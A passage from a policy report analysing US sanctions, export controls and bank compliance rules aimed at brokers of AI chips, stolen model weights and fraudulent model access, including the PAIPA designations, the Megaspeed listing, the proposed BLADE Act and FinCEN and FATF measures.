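The State Department listed Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates under PAIPA. On the same day, OFAC blocked Zelenyuk, his company and several associates under Executive Order 13694, the 2015 cyber-sanctions order. That order covers people outside the United States who, for commercial advantage or private gain, receive or use trade secrets they know were stolen by cyber means, if the theft poses a similar threat. The order could apply to the buyer of hacked model weights as well as the seller.

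Operation Zero is the closest precedent for a broker of stolen weights. It allegedly bought exploits from an insider at a contractor and resold them, and having an affiliate in a third country did not protect it. The case was unusually strong because the thief had already confessed and the contractor had developed the exploits exclusively for the American government and its allies. The government would have to establish much more against a broker who bought a laboratory's weights from an anonymous hacker, although still only to an administrative standard.

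PAIPA's second reported use concerned AI directly. On 29 January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about AI technology to benefit himself and Chinese companies. On 19 October, the State Department listed five Chinese entities that it connected to him. The Office of Foreign Assets Control's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) shows that at least two of them are funds of Miracle Plus, a Beijing start-up incubator. According to his indictment, Ding presented his own start-up at the incubator's investor conference in November 2023.

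It is unclear what the funds allegedly did. The State Department's announcement did not identify the five entities individually, according to *October 19, 2026* (2026), a post on Mr. Sanctions, a blog that tracks OFAC's lists. Investing in a company built on stolen secrets could count as supporting a theft or as benefiting from one. The distinction may matter under PAIPA because only benefiting clearly requires knowledge. Prosecutors said that Ding uploaded Google's files between May 2022 and May 2023, so some of the theft took place before the Act covered it.

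Each fund received five penalties, the legal minimum. Under the first and most severe, OFAC blocked all of the fund's property and prohibited all transactions with it except the importation of goods. With that block in place, a $10 million limit on American bank loans makes little practical difference. The funds' names appear on OFAC's "Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List", so a bank that checks customers only against the better-known list of Specially Designated Nationals could miss that all of a fund's property is blocked.

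### Listing a compute company for a risk

BIS can add a company to the Entity List without alleging that it has diverted chips. On 23 November 2026 it filed a rule that added Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys and operates AI servers, and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny points out that the rule contains no claim that any of them diverted a chip.

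BIS could blacklist Megaspeed while a criminal investigation was still under way. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) cites a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments that American authorities had opened an inquiry into the company in 2024. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia added Megaspeed to an internal list of customers it would not supply. Responsibility for the criminal investigation later passed to the Justice Department. Nvidia, the main American supplier of the chips in question, had been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for more than a year by the time BIS listed it.

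CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) describes one of the listed companies as a subsidiary of Alibaba. If Alibaba contested the listing, evidence of past innocence would not fully answer a finding about future risk. Records accounting for every chip would help, but the committee could accept them and still conclude that the subsidiary's customers or ownership made diversion too likely. Alibaba would have to satisfy every department on the committee to get the subsidiary off the list.

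How much the listing adds is disputed. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, criticized BIS for leaving out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends a listing to many foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but a Taiwanese company makes most of them. McGuire argued that without the footnote, the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy the chips.

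McGuire's point goes too far for the most powerful chips, because a separate rule already brings those under American control wherever they are made. Since 19 November, a local company in Singapore has needed a licence for such chips whether or not it is listed, but the listing means BIS would now refuse Megaspeed by default. McGuire's point is stronger for less powerful chips made abroad, which fall outside the separate rule. The listing also covers American spare parts and software updates, so it could gradually make Megaspeed's existing servers harder to maintain, but it does not stop the company from renting them out.

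The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the Affiliates Rule, BIS's version of the 50 percent rule, suspended until 10 January 2027. BIS therefore had to name all seven companies. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that the suspension applies to companies worldwide, not only to Chinese ones. If Megaspeed formed an eighth company now, the listing would not automatically cover it, but BIS could add it by name. A supplier who knew the new company was buying for Megaspeed would still need a licence.

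The Affiliates Rule will come back into force on 10 January 2027 unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS has not said whether it will change the rule before then. The firm also warns that exporters must still follow up on signs that a listed company owns part of a customer.

### The accusations about distillation

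BIS and OFAC know how to list a company that smuggles servers or buys stolen files. Access brokers are harder to fit into existing programmes, and the pressure to sanction them comes mostly from the dispute over distillation.

Anthropic made the most detailed public accusation in February 2026, alleging that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000, about 1 percent of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Brokers were central to the allegation, because Anthropic said that one proxy network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

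OpenAI made a related accusation in early 2025, suggesting that DeepSeek had trained its R1 model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In documents accompanying the R1 paper, which *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models to train R1. It conceded that the underlying model had been trained on web pages that may have included text produced by other companies' models. The denial doesn't address Anthropic's later figures.

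Anthropic's figures come from its own logs, and no court appears to have tested them. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The case against any one account therefore depends on patterns across many accounts, such as shared payment details or repeated questions about one skill. These patterns can be good evidence of a coordinated operation, but they are weaker evidence of who was behind it, particularly if a transfer station mixed a laboratory's requests with those of ordinary customers.

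The government has largely accepted the developers' account. The White House first promised action in April, according to *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (Associated Press, 2026). In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese firms' covert, industrial-scale distillation crosses the line into theft (Güldoğan, 2026). But by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of openly published models on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

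Bessent's qualification matters legally because PAIPA requires the theft of a trade secret. A model's ordinary answers are not secret from the customers who receive them, and American trade-secret law allows people to learn how a product works by studying it. The government's best reply may be *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which a rival used a program to collect millions of the free life-insurance quotes a company offered online. A federal appeals court in Atlanta held that taking so much of the underlying database could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

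A laboratory that used false identities to collect millions of answers would be in a similar position, since misrepresentation counts as improper means under the law. The argument would be even stronger if the laboratory had obtained reasoning that the developer tried to keep hidden. This would still be a new use of PAIPA, and the Act would apply to a broker only if the broker took part in the theft, supported it or benefited from it. It would not cover a transfer station whose customers only wanted help with their code.

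### The BLADE Act

Congress has considered a sanctions law specifically for these cases. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, has two sponsors from each party. It would be the first American sanctions statute to name access brokers as targets.

The bill calls that broker a "fraudulent account network provider", meaning a foreign person who "knowingly and intentionally creates, obtains, maintains, sells, brokers, or otherwise provides access" to certain accounts. These are accounts that let a "person of concern" use a closed American model that the developer's location restrictions would otherwise block. Persons of concern include everyone in China or Russia, and companies anywhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in either country. The Commerce Department could add other countries under American arms embargoes.

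The knowledge requirement protects a lawful aggregator whose customer lied about its location. But the definition does not depend on what the customer does with the model, so it covers even a reseller who supplies only hobbyists. The words "network" and "provider" suggest someone who supplies other people, so a court would probably not apply the definition to a student in Chengdu who creates an account for himself, even though a literal reading might cover him.

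The bill separately defines a **model extraction attack** as the unauthorised extraction of a model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The attacker must also have bypassed access controls, used false credentials, or broken terms that specifically prohibit this use. The definition excludes training that the developer permits. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, coordination between accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule.

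**Internet-freedom tools** get an exception. A firm does not become an account provider merely by creating or transmitting location information so that people in China can reach the internet for free expression. This protects virtual private networks, which make users appear to be in another country. A firm would lose that protection if it also sold its users logins to Claude.

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to identify the persons of concern who had carried out attacks or were account providers. Developers could contribute evidence but would not have to. Three consequences would follow, and each has its own conditions:

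| Person identified | Public list of attackers | Entity List | Asset freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese laboratory that carried out an attack in the past year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beijing account seller who facilitated an attack | No | Yes | Yes |
| Beijing account seller whose customers only write code | No | No | Yes |
| Independent account seller in Singapore | No | No | No |

The third row is odd because a seller who had nothing to do with distillation would avoid the Entity List but receive the harsher penalty, blocking. The bill reserves the Entity List for those who carried out or facilitated attacks, but it directs the President to block "each person of concern" the department has identified, including those identified only as account providers. The Senate may not have intended this. The bill's Entity List provision also covers subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed party,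 whether or not the Affiliates Rule is in force.

Blocking would be mandatory, with exceptions for humanitarian trade and for American intelligence and police work. The President could waive the penalties for someone after certifying to Congress that the waiver was in the national interest and explaining why. Anyone who dealt with a blocked broker, or caused someone else to, would face IEEPA's penalties, so a developer that had been tolerating a reseller would have to stop once the reseller was blocked.

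The word "shall" may have less effect than it appears to. The duty to block applies only to people the Commerce Department has identified, and the department could identify few or none. PAIPA also requires the President to report thieves and impose penalties, yet nobody was listed under it for three years. Unlike many sanctions laws, the BLADE Act also doesn't waive IEEPA's requirement of a declared national emergency, although the President could probably rely on the emergency declared for the existing cyber sanctions.

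### The broker in a third country

The last row of the table shows the most serious gap in the bill as introduced. The definition of an account provider covers "any foreign person", but the department has to determine only which persons of concern are providers, and the penalties apply only to persons of concern. Suppose two Singaporeans own a Singapore company that sells 500 accounts to a laboratory in Shenzhen. The company isn't in China and has no Chinese parent, and its customer does the extracting. It meets the bill's definition of an account provider, but none of the penalties would apply to it.

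The government could argue otherwise in two ways. First, a person "operating under the direction or control" of a Chinese company also counts as a person of concern, and a reseller who opened accounts on a laboratory's instructions might fit that phrase. But most suppliers follow their customers' orders, so a court would hesitate to treat an ordinary sale as control. Second, the government could argue that the reseller was itself conducting an attack. That is also difficult, because the bill distinguishes facilitating an attack from conducting one.

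Many transfer stations operate from China, so the gap would not affect them, but it would help the merchants abroad who supply their logins. OFAC could still use its ordinary powers against such a merchant if it had first blocked the laboratory, because the cyber-sanctions order also covers people who materially assist a blocked person. Congress could close the gap more directly by replacing "persons of concern" with "foreign persons" where the bill deals with account providers.

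The main House bill, as introduced, has the same problem. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines account providers in nearly the same words and has officials identify only those that are "entities of concern". It gives the initial assessment to the State Department, while the Senate bill gives it to Commerce. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill in April and approved it 43 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, so the House may eventually vote on different wording.

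The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) describes the committee's version as applying export controls and sanctions to "any foreign entities" that illicitly access American models. This broader-sounding wording comes from the budget agency's summary, not the bill's text. The office expects the bill to affect very few additional people or companies. It estimates that running the programme will cost $35 million through 2031, mostly for sharing information about threats and writing reports.

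Neither bill appears to have become law by late November. At the end of August, PolicyRisk's *BLADE Act* still listed the Senate bill as introduced. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

A third proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would impose no penalties. The bill, which two House members introduced in October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting them, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026).

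### Should a company's terms lead to sanctions?

The main objection to both sanctions bills is that a private company would help decide who faces a government penalty. In *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a Taiwanese news report on the House bill, 何 (2026) explains that terms of service are an unclear basis for federal sanctions because they differ between companies and can change often.

Under the Senate bill, a reseller in Beijing could face a mandatory freeze for selling a Chinese customer access to one American model, but no sanction for selling the same customer a similar model whose developer had no location restrictions. The result could also depend on how a developer phrased its refusal. Anthropic excludes majority-Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate, but the bill mentions only "location restrictions". A reseller who supplied a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could argue that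 Anthropic had refused the customer because of its ownership, not its location.

Private decisions often matter in law. Whether someone is trespassing depends on the owner's permission, and information is a trade secret only if its owner tries to keep it secret. In those cases, a court can examine the owner's decision before imposing a penalty. But a sanctioned account seller could lose its property and its access to American banks before any court had heard the case, on evidence largely from the company complaining about it.

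The bill would also bar the Commerce Department, when it publishes its list of attackers, from disclosing a developer's confidential information without the developer's permission. The critics in 何's report want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, which seems a reasonable minimum. Even a good detection system makes too many mistakes to justify a freeze by itself. Zhou reports that Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its new system below 0.1 percent. If that rate applied to accounts, screening 10 million of them could wrongly flag up to 10,000 customers. Leaving a sanctions list can take years, whereas a developer can restore an account it closed by mistake in an afternoon.

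Supporters of sanctions answer that ordinary law can't reach these sellers. Anthropic could sue a Beijing reseller and win by default, but it would struggle to collect anything in China. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and the fraud theory is untested even for a defendant in custody. According to 何, the White House concluded in a memorandum that the laws on computer fraud and trade secrets were inadequate for large-scale extraction. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the House bill, adds that distillation helps China evade the controls on AI chips, because copying a model's abilities takes less computing power than developing them independently.

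These are good reasons to allow administrative penalties, which exist partly for people whom courts can't reach, but they don't justify making penalties mandatory for someone who sold coding help to hobbyists. FDD Action's argument about chips concerns laboratories that copy models, so it doesn't apply to a customer who never trains one. The argument about courts is also weaker for a broker in Singapore, because a developer could sue there and Singapore has an extradition treaty with the United States.

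The critics in 何's report suggest limiting the law to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. For brokers, that would mean blocking only those who knew, or deliberately avoided learning, that a customer was extracting a model's abilities on a large scale. This limit would make some sellers harder to sanction, because a transfer station may not know why a customer sends so many questions. But developers could send a seller evidence of extraction from its accounts, and a seller who kept supplying that customer could no longer plausibly claim ignorance.

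## What can banks and payment rules do?

Banks can do a lot about brokers who buy chips in bulk, because those purchases usually involve large dollar transfers between companies. They can do less about rented computing power and very little about someone who sells $20 logins.

### One payment, three banks

Suppose a laboratory in Shenzhen sends $3 million to a trading company in Singapore, which orders ten AI servers from a distributor in California. The trading company pays in dollars from its account at a Singapore bank. That bank sends the payment through a correspondent, an American bank in New York that holds a dollar account for it, and the correspondent passes the money to the distributor's bank.

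The Singapore bank knows the most. It has a file on the trading company's owners and stated business, it can see that the money arrived from Shenzhen a few days earlier, and it can ask for the invoice.

The New York bank's customer is the Singapore bank, not the trading company. The New York bank receives an electronic message with the names, addresses and account numbers of the payer and the payee, the amount, and perhaps an invoice number. The transfer from Shenzhen doesn't appear in this message because it was a separate payment. The distributor's bank in California sees a foreign company paying a server distributor, which is normal.

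None of the three sees where the servers go after Singapore. A bank learns more if the buyer uses a letter of credit, under which the bank pays only after examining invoices and shipping documents. But most trade doesn't use one, and the documents can be false. According to Morrison Foerster, the smugglers in Operation Gatekeeper labelled AI chips as "adapters" and "contactor controllers".

Sometimes a bank can find reason for suspicion in the customer's file alone. In the 2025 Florida case, the alleged front company, Janford Realtor, had no legitimate role in the chip industry. A bank that saw an apparent real estate agency receive nearly $4 million from China and order AI chips would have had good reason to ask why. A broker with a more plausible company name would be harder to notice.

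Payments for rented computing power give a bank less information. A Chinese company's monthly payment to a data centre in Johor looks the same whether the company is renting restricted chips or storing ordinary files. For model access, the only dollar payment may be the broker's card payment to the developer, which resembles that of any small software firm.

### Checking names

A bank's first duty is sanctions screening, in which software compares the parties to a payment with OFAC's lists, usually within seconds. An American bank that freezes a blocked person's money has ten business days to report the freeze to OFAC. In the example, the software finds no match because OFAC has not blocked the laboratory or the trading company.

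BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024) recommends that banks weigh a match with the Entity List heavily when they assess a customer's risk, find out whether the customer trades in controlled goods, and ask it to certify that it has adequate controls. A match doesn't require banks to impose a freeze.

BIS does not generally expect banks to check its lists before each payment goes through. It does expect this for cross-border payments that are likely to involve exports, but only for its most serious categories. These include people it has barred from American exports, certain military-intelligence bodies, and Entity List companies that carry particular footnotes or have links to weapons of mass destruction.

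BIS did not include Footnote 4, one of those footnotes, when it listed the Singapore compute company Megaspeed in November 2026. Megaspeed therefore appears to fall outside the group whose payments BIS recommends checking in real time. A bank could still screen for it, and should consider the listing when it reviews Megaspeed as a customer.

### Reporting suspicions

American banks must generally file a suspicious-activity report within 30 days of detecting a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, and they must not tell the customer. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, asks banks to mark those about export controls with the search term "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT", or with a separate term for Russia and Belarus. The global term covers AI chips along with every other controlled item.

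A report can change the bank's legal position, although it doesn't stop a payment. BIS may reply with information establishing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. It then expects the bank to stop financing or servicing the goods, if necessary by closing the customer's account.

These reports are hard to evaluate because they are secret. Prosecutors in the chip cases have relied on wire transfers as evidence, but the public record doesn't show whether a bank's report started any of the investigations or whether agents obtained the bank records later.

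### When a bank's financing is itself a violation

General Prohibition Ten, a BIS rule, bars dealing in a controlled item with knowledge of a violation. It prohibits a dealer from reselling servers it knows were smuggled, and a bank from knowingly financing or servicing such items, even in part. The rule applies to people of any nationality in any country, so it binds a bank in Singapore as well as one in New York.

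If a bank deliberately avoids the facts about an export, BIS can infer that it knew them. But BIS accepts in its October 2024 guidance that a bank usually can't judge each export before paying. It recommends that banks review transactions afterwards instead, because what they learn from one payment can give them knowledge about the next.

BIS's joint notices with FinCEN list many warning signs of export-control evasion. The guidance singles out four that can be enough to establish knowledge if the bank can't resolve them:

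- A customer refuses to give details of the end user, the end use or the company's ownership.
- A party's name matches or resembles one on a restricted list.
- A company shares premises with a party on the Entity List or OFAC's list of blocked persons, or uses an address that BIS has identified as risky.
- A payment due to come from a country of concern is rerouted at the last minute through another country or company.

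In the example, the fourth sign would appear if the laboratory had first arranged to pay the distributor from Shenzhen and then switched to the trading company. The bank could resolve its doubts by confirming that the servers don't need a licence or by getting a copy of the licence from the customer. BIS won't confirm to third parties that a licence exists, but a bank with the application number can track the application's status online.

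Paul Weiss says the guidance appears to be the first formal indication that BIS could take enforcement action against banks themselves. Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2024), in *BIS Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions, Highlighting Compliance Considerations for Non-Exporters*, note that the guidance creates no new legal requirement but implicitly raises expectations. BIS does not appear to have announced a penalty against a bank under General Prohibition Ten since issuing it, so banks don't yet know how much ignorance BIS will excuse.

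The prohibition works best against hardware brokers, because it applies only to items under BIS's rules. Model access generally isn't such an item, so a bank that knowingly handles a transfer station's money doesn't break this rule. If a data centre rents computing power to a Chinese company above the November 2026 threshold without a licence, a bank that knowingly finances the data centre's chips is financing a violation. It is less clear whether a bank that only processes the Chinese company's rent is "servicing" the chips. The regulation's wording is broad enough for BIS to argue that it is, but no court appears to have decided the point.

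BIS has also applied the prohibition to Chinese chips. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) explains that BIS presumes Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D were made or supplied in breach of its rules. A bank in Dubai that finances a purchase of Ascend chips therefore takes a legal risk too, even though many people would consider them the lawful alternative to smuggled Nvidia chips.

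### Guidance on AI chips

The May 2025 BIS guidance that covered Huawei also gave exporters warning signs for AI chips and data centres. A lender could use one of these signs, a mismatch between the chips a customer orders and the power, cooling and space it has for them. But as of early December 2026, FinCEN does not appear to have issued an alert to banks specifically about AI chips or computing, although it published several on other subjects that year.

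The closest parallel is FinCEN's September 2026 alert on Iranian airlines, which buy American aircraft parts through front companies in third countries. National Law Review's *FinCEN's Iranian Aviation Alert* lists the alert's warning signs, including a recently formed technology or logistics company that has hidden owners and little online presence and makes large purchases from Western firms. Such a company may give a home address, or share an address with similar companies formed at about the same time. The alert also warns of forged BIS and OFAC licences, so a copy from the customer may not be enough to prove that a sale is licensed.

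FinCEN could adapt much of this for chips. It would be less useful for model access, because a transfer station doesn't need to make large purchases or obtain shipping documents. National Law Review's *FinCEN's IRGC Alert*, on the finances of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, explains that banks usually deal with an unremarkable company rather than the sanctioned party, and that the transactions look odd only to someone who knows what to look for, which is also true of AI brokers.

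### Lenders to data centres

The November 2026 rule on remote access imposes duties on suppliers and data centres but has no separate compliance programme for lenders. A lender can still lose money if its borrower breaks the rule, and General Prohibition Ten applies if the lender knows about the violation and keeps financing the chips. A finance company that buys servers and leases them to the operator may also count as a supplier, and would then have to check the data centre's customers itself.

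Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains the commercial risks. A licence can arrive late or not at all, which delays the project or stops it from serving the customer whose rent was to repay the loan. For example, a Malaysian data centre may earn half its income from one Chinese tenant. If the arrangement exceeds the threshold, the operator needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, and the lender can't assume BIS will grant one.

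The rule can also reduce the value of the collateral. If the borrower defaults and the lender repossesses the chips, the lender now generally needs a licence to sell them to another company in Malaysia, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The lender's easiest buyers may therefore be American cloud companies, which could offer less because they would know this.

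The law firm Katten advises lenders to examine export controls before lending and to make a violation an event of default. It gives similar advice to companies that bundle data-centre debts into securities, and suggests that they consider disclosing the rule to investors. The rule does not require these steps, but they could work well because a lender can demand a customer list before it releases the next instalment, while a bank that only handles the rent has little leverage.

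### Cutting a bank off from the dollar

The Treasury has stronger measures for foreign banks that ignore its warnings. Under its secondary sanctions on Iran, it can restrict or close a bank's accounts in the United States if the bank knowingly facilitates a significant transaction for certain blocked persons, or one that supplies Iran with significant goods or services for a covered sector, such as technology. A bank in Dubai that knowingly handles a large payment for AI servers bound for Tehran risks its access to dollars, even if the servers are Chinese and the payment is in dirhams.

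On 4 November, OFAC added a secondary-sanctions warning to more than 1,000 existing entries on its list of blocked persons. Steptoe notes that the change added no new targets, but screening software may now display the warning when a payment matches one of them. OFAC can also block a bank outright, as it did in September with Golden Global Bank of Turkey, which had reportedly handled transactions worth tens of millions of dollars for a branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to Legal 500. No equivalent threat appears to cover foreign banks that handle payments for chips bound for unsanctioned Chinese laboratories.

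FinCEN has two main powers to cut off a foreign institution without using sanctions law. Both require it to find that the institution is of "primary money laundering concern". Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets it bar American banks from keeping accounts for the institution. Section 9714 of the Combating Russian Money Laundering Act lets it prohibit transfers of funds to or from the institution, but only in connection with Russian illicit finance.

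FinCEN used the Russian power on 6 November 2026 against **MEXC Global**, a cryptocurrency exchange incorporated in the Seychelles. According to Steptoe, FinCEN alleged that at least $16.7 billion linked to crime, including cybercrime and sanctions evasion, had passed through the exchange in five years. The allegations included dealings with Garantex, a sanctioned Russian exchange, and more than $1 billion in direct transactions with Iranian exchanges. The order prohibits American financial institutions from sending money to MEXC or receiving money from it. FinCEN postponed its effective date from 10 December to 9 January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Delays MEXC Global Funds Ban to January 9, 2027* (2026).

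As part of its campaign against Iran's financial networks, FinCEN proposed a rule on 28 August that would cut off Banque Misr UAE, the Emirati arm of an Egyptian state-owned bank, from American correspondent accounts. The rule would also require American banks to carry out special checks, which in rules of this kind usually aim to stop the excluded bank from using another foreign bank's account.

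Neither action concerned AI, but both show what the Treasury could do to a financial institution in a hub. It would need a different factual case against one that served AI brokers. Section 9714 requires a Russian connection, which payments for a Chinese laboratory would not normally have. Section 311 would fit better, because smuggling goods out of the United States can be the underlying crime in a money-laundering case. FinCEN might use it against a bank that repeatedly handled money from chip smuggling, but would struggle to use it against one whose customers had only broken Anthropic's terms of service.

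Merely proposing a section 311 measure can cause a bank to fail. In February 2018, FinCEN proposed one against ABLV, a Latvian bank whose customers allegedly included parties connected to North Korea's weapons programmes. Depositors withdrew their money, and within two weeks the European Central Bank declared that ABLV was failing or likely to fail. Such a severe measure is hard to justify against a bank that overlooked a few server purchases, so its main use against AI brokers would be as a threat.

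### The international standard on proliferation financing

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. It publishes 40 recommendations, which most countries have agreed to follow, and arranges for countries to assess one another.

The FATF's Recommendation 7 requires countries to freeze without delay the assets of people and companies sanctioned under United Nations Security Council resolutions on weapons of mass destruction. It has mainly concerned North Korea and Iran. Since 2020, Recommendation 1 has required countries, banks and certain other businesses to assess and reduce their proliferation-financing risks. But the FATF defines those risks only as the possible breach, evasion or non-implementation of the sanctions under Recommendation 7.

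A bank must therefore freeze a payment for AI servers from a North Korean company on the UN list. It has no duty under either recommendation if the same payment comes from an unsanctioned Chinese laboratory, because the Security Council has imposed no such sanctions on China's AI companies. China has a veto, so the Council is very unlikely to impose them.

In 2010 the FATF used a broader working definition of proliferation financing, which included funds for the "brokering" of weapons and related dual-use goods in violation of national laws. That could cover a broker who broke only a national export control, but it was limited to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. To cover commercial AI chips or model access, the FATF would have to widen its standard beyond those weapons, which would require consensus among its members, including China.

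The FATF's ordinary money-laundering standards are more useful because they require countries to criminalise laundering the proceeds of serious offences, including fraud, theft and smuggling. A bank in a FATF-compliant country should therefore report a customer it suspects of moving money from stolen chip designs, whether or not anyone regards AI as a proliferation risk. But a broker who breaks only an American export rule may not have committed such an offence under the law of the bank's country.

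The FATF's **grey list** names countries that have serious weaknesses in their controls and have agreed to fix them. Foreign banks often ask more questions after a country is listed, even though the listing is not a sanction and the FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to every customer from that country. The European Union usually adds grey-listed countries to its own high-risk list, which does require extra checks. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

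An average can be misleading for a rich hub. The United Arab Emirates was on the FATF's grey list from March 2022 to February 2024, and its foreign direct investment inflows rose in 2023. Grey-listing also gives the United States little leverage over AI brokers. The FATF could list a hub for supervising its banks badly, and the hub might then detect more illicit payments of every kind. But the FATF's standards provide no basis for listing a hub merely because it declined to enforce American chip rules.

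### Investors in a broker

American rules on outbound investment can stop some brokers from raising money in the United States. A Treasury programme in force since January 2025 prohibits some investments in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months.

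Congress gave the programme a statutory basis in December 2025 with the COINS Act (summarised by Mondaq). The Act adds high-performance computing to the covered technologies. It extends the rules beyond China, including Hong Kong and Macau, to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. It also covers foreign companies that act under the direction of a covered person. The Treasury proposed regulations to implement the Act in October 2026 and accepted comments until 7 December. The statutory deadline for the final rules is in March 2027.

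Whether these rules cover an investment depends on what the company does and on its links to a listed country. A venture fund that invests in a Chinese laboratory's Singapore chip-design venture could break them. A fund that buys shares in an independently owned Singapore reseller of Claude logins probably would not, because reselling access is different from developing an AI system. A compute broker controlled from China is a harder case that may depend on how the final rules define high-performance computing.

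The Act also has exceptions for bank lending and payment processing, so a correspondent bank that only passes on an investor's money doesn't have to judge the investment. But the Act covers some debt financing, so a fund can't avoid the rules just by calling its investment a loan.

### Do payment controls work well enough?

The argument for using banks is that many transactions pass through a few of them. MassPoint quotes BIS's claim: "Every export – every single one – has a related financial transaction." CHIPS, the main private system for large dollar payments, has only about 40 direct participants, which are much easier to instruct than every freight company in Southeast Asia. Supervisors also already examine these participants' controls.

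Foreign banks also respond to threats. After an American order in December 2023 exposed them to penalties for handling payments for Russia's military industry, many Chinese banks delayed or refused payments from Russia. Some of the refused payments were for ordinary goods. The threat worked because losing access to dollars would have cost those banks far more than they earned from Russian customers. Most banks that serve a chip broker would also lose far more from being cut off from dollars than they earn from the broker.

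The first objection to relying on banks to detect these payments is the number of false alarms. Suppose a bank handles a million electronics payments a year, of which 100 pay for smuggled chips. If its system catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it produces about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. These figures are invented, but any search for a rare event has the same problem. FinCEN says suspicious-activity reports can include lawful activity and don't verify that anyone committed a crime, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* (2026).

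Banks also have trouble recognising what a payment is for. FinCEN analysed more than 135,000 reports from 2020 to 2024 linked to Chinese money-laundering networks. Only 512 of them, about 0.4 percent, mentioned laundering through trade, according to Global Trade Review's *US fires warning over Mexican cartels, Chinese money laundering networks*. FinCEN found others that involved trade but did not mention it. If banks often miss the role of trade in reports they have already decided to file, they are unlikely to recognise an AI server from the word "equipment" on a wire transfer.

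Lawful firms bear much of the burden. A bank that earns a few thousand dollars a year from a Singapore electronics dealer may close the account rather than pay someone to investigate an alert. It cannot tell the dealer whether it has filed a report, so the dealer may never learn what to correct. The warning about shared premises is especially hard on small companies, because many of them use the same company-services firm's address as their registered address. BIS encourages caution by recommending that banks refuse further business when they can't resolve one of the four signs.

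American policy is moving towards fewer routine checks. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes proposals to have banks concentrate on higher-risk customers and to have supervisors penalise serious failures instead of technical ones. These changes could free bank staff to examine chip payments, if FinCEN told banks that such payments were a priority. But in August FinCEN permanently ended the requirement for American companies to report their owners to the government. Several of the chip cases involved small American companies, so investigators have lost a possible way to find out who owned them. Banks still generally have to identify the owners of their business customers.

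Better guidance would help most with hardware purchases, particularly at the hub bank, which can compare the source of the money with what the customer is buying. It would help much less with model access. American banks must pass on the payer's identifying details with transfers of $3,000 or more. A 2020 proposal would have lowered that limit to $250 for international transfers. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew it on 6 November 2026, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The lower limit would still not have covered a $200 monthly subscription, and a bank that knew who paid for the subscription wouldn't know who was using the account.

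## Do treaties or brokering laws cover AI capabilities?

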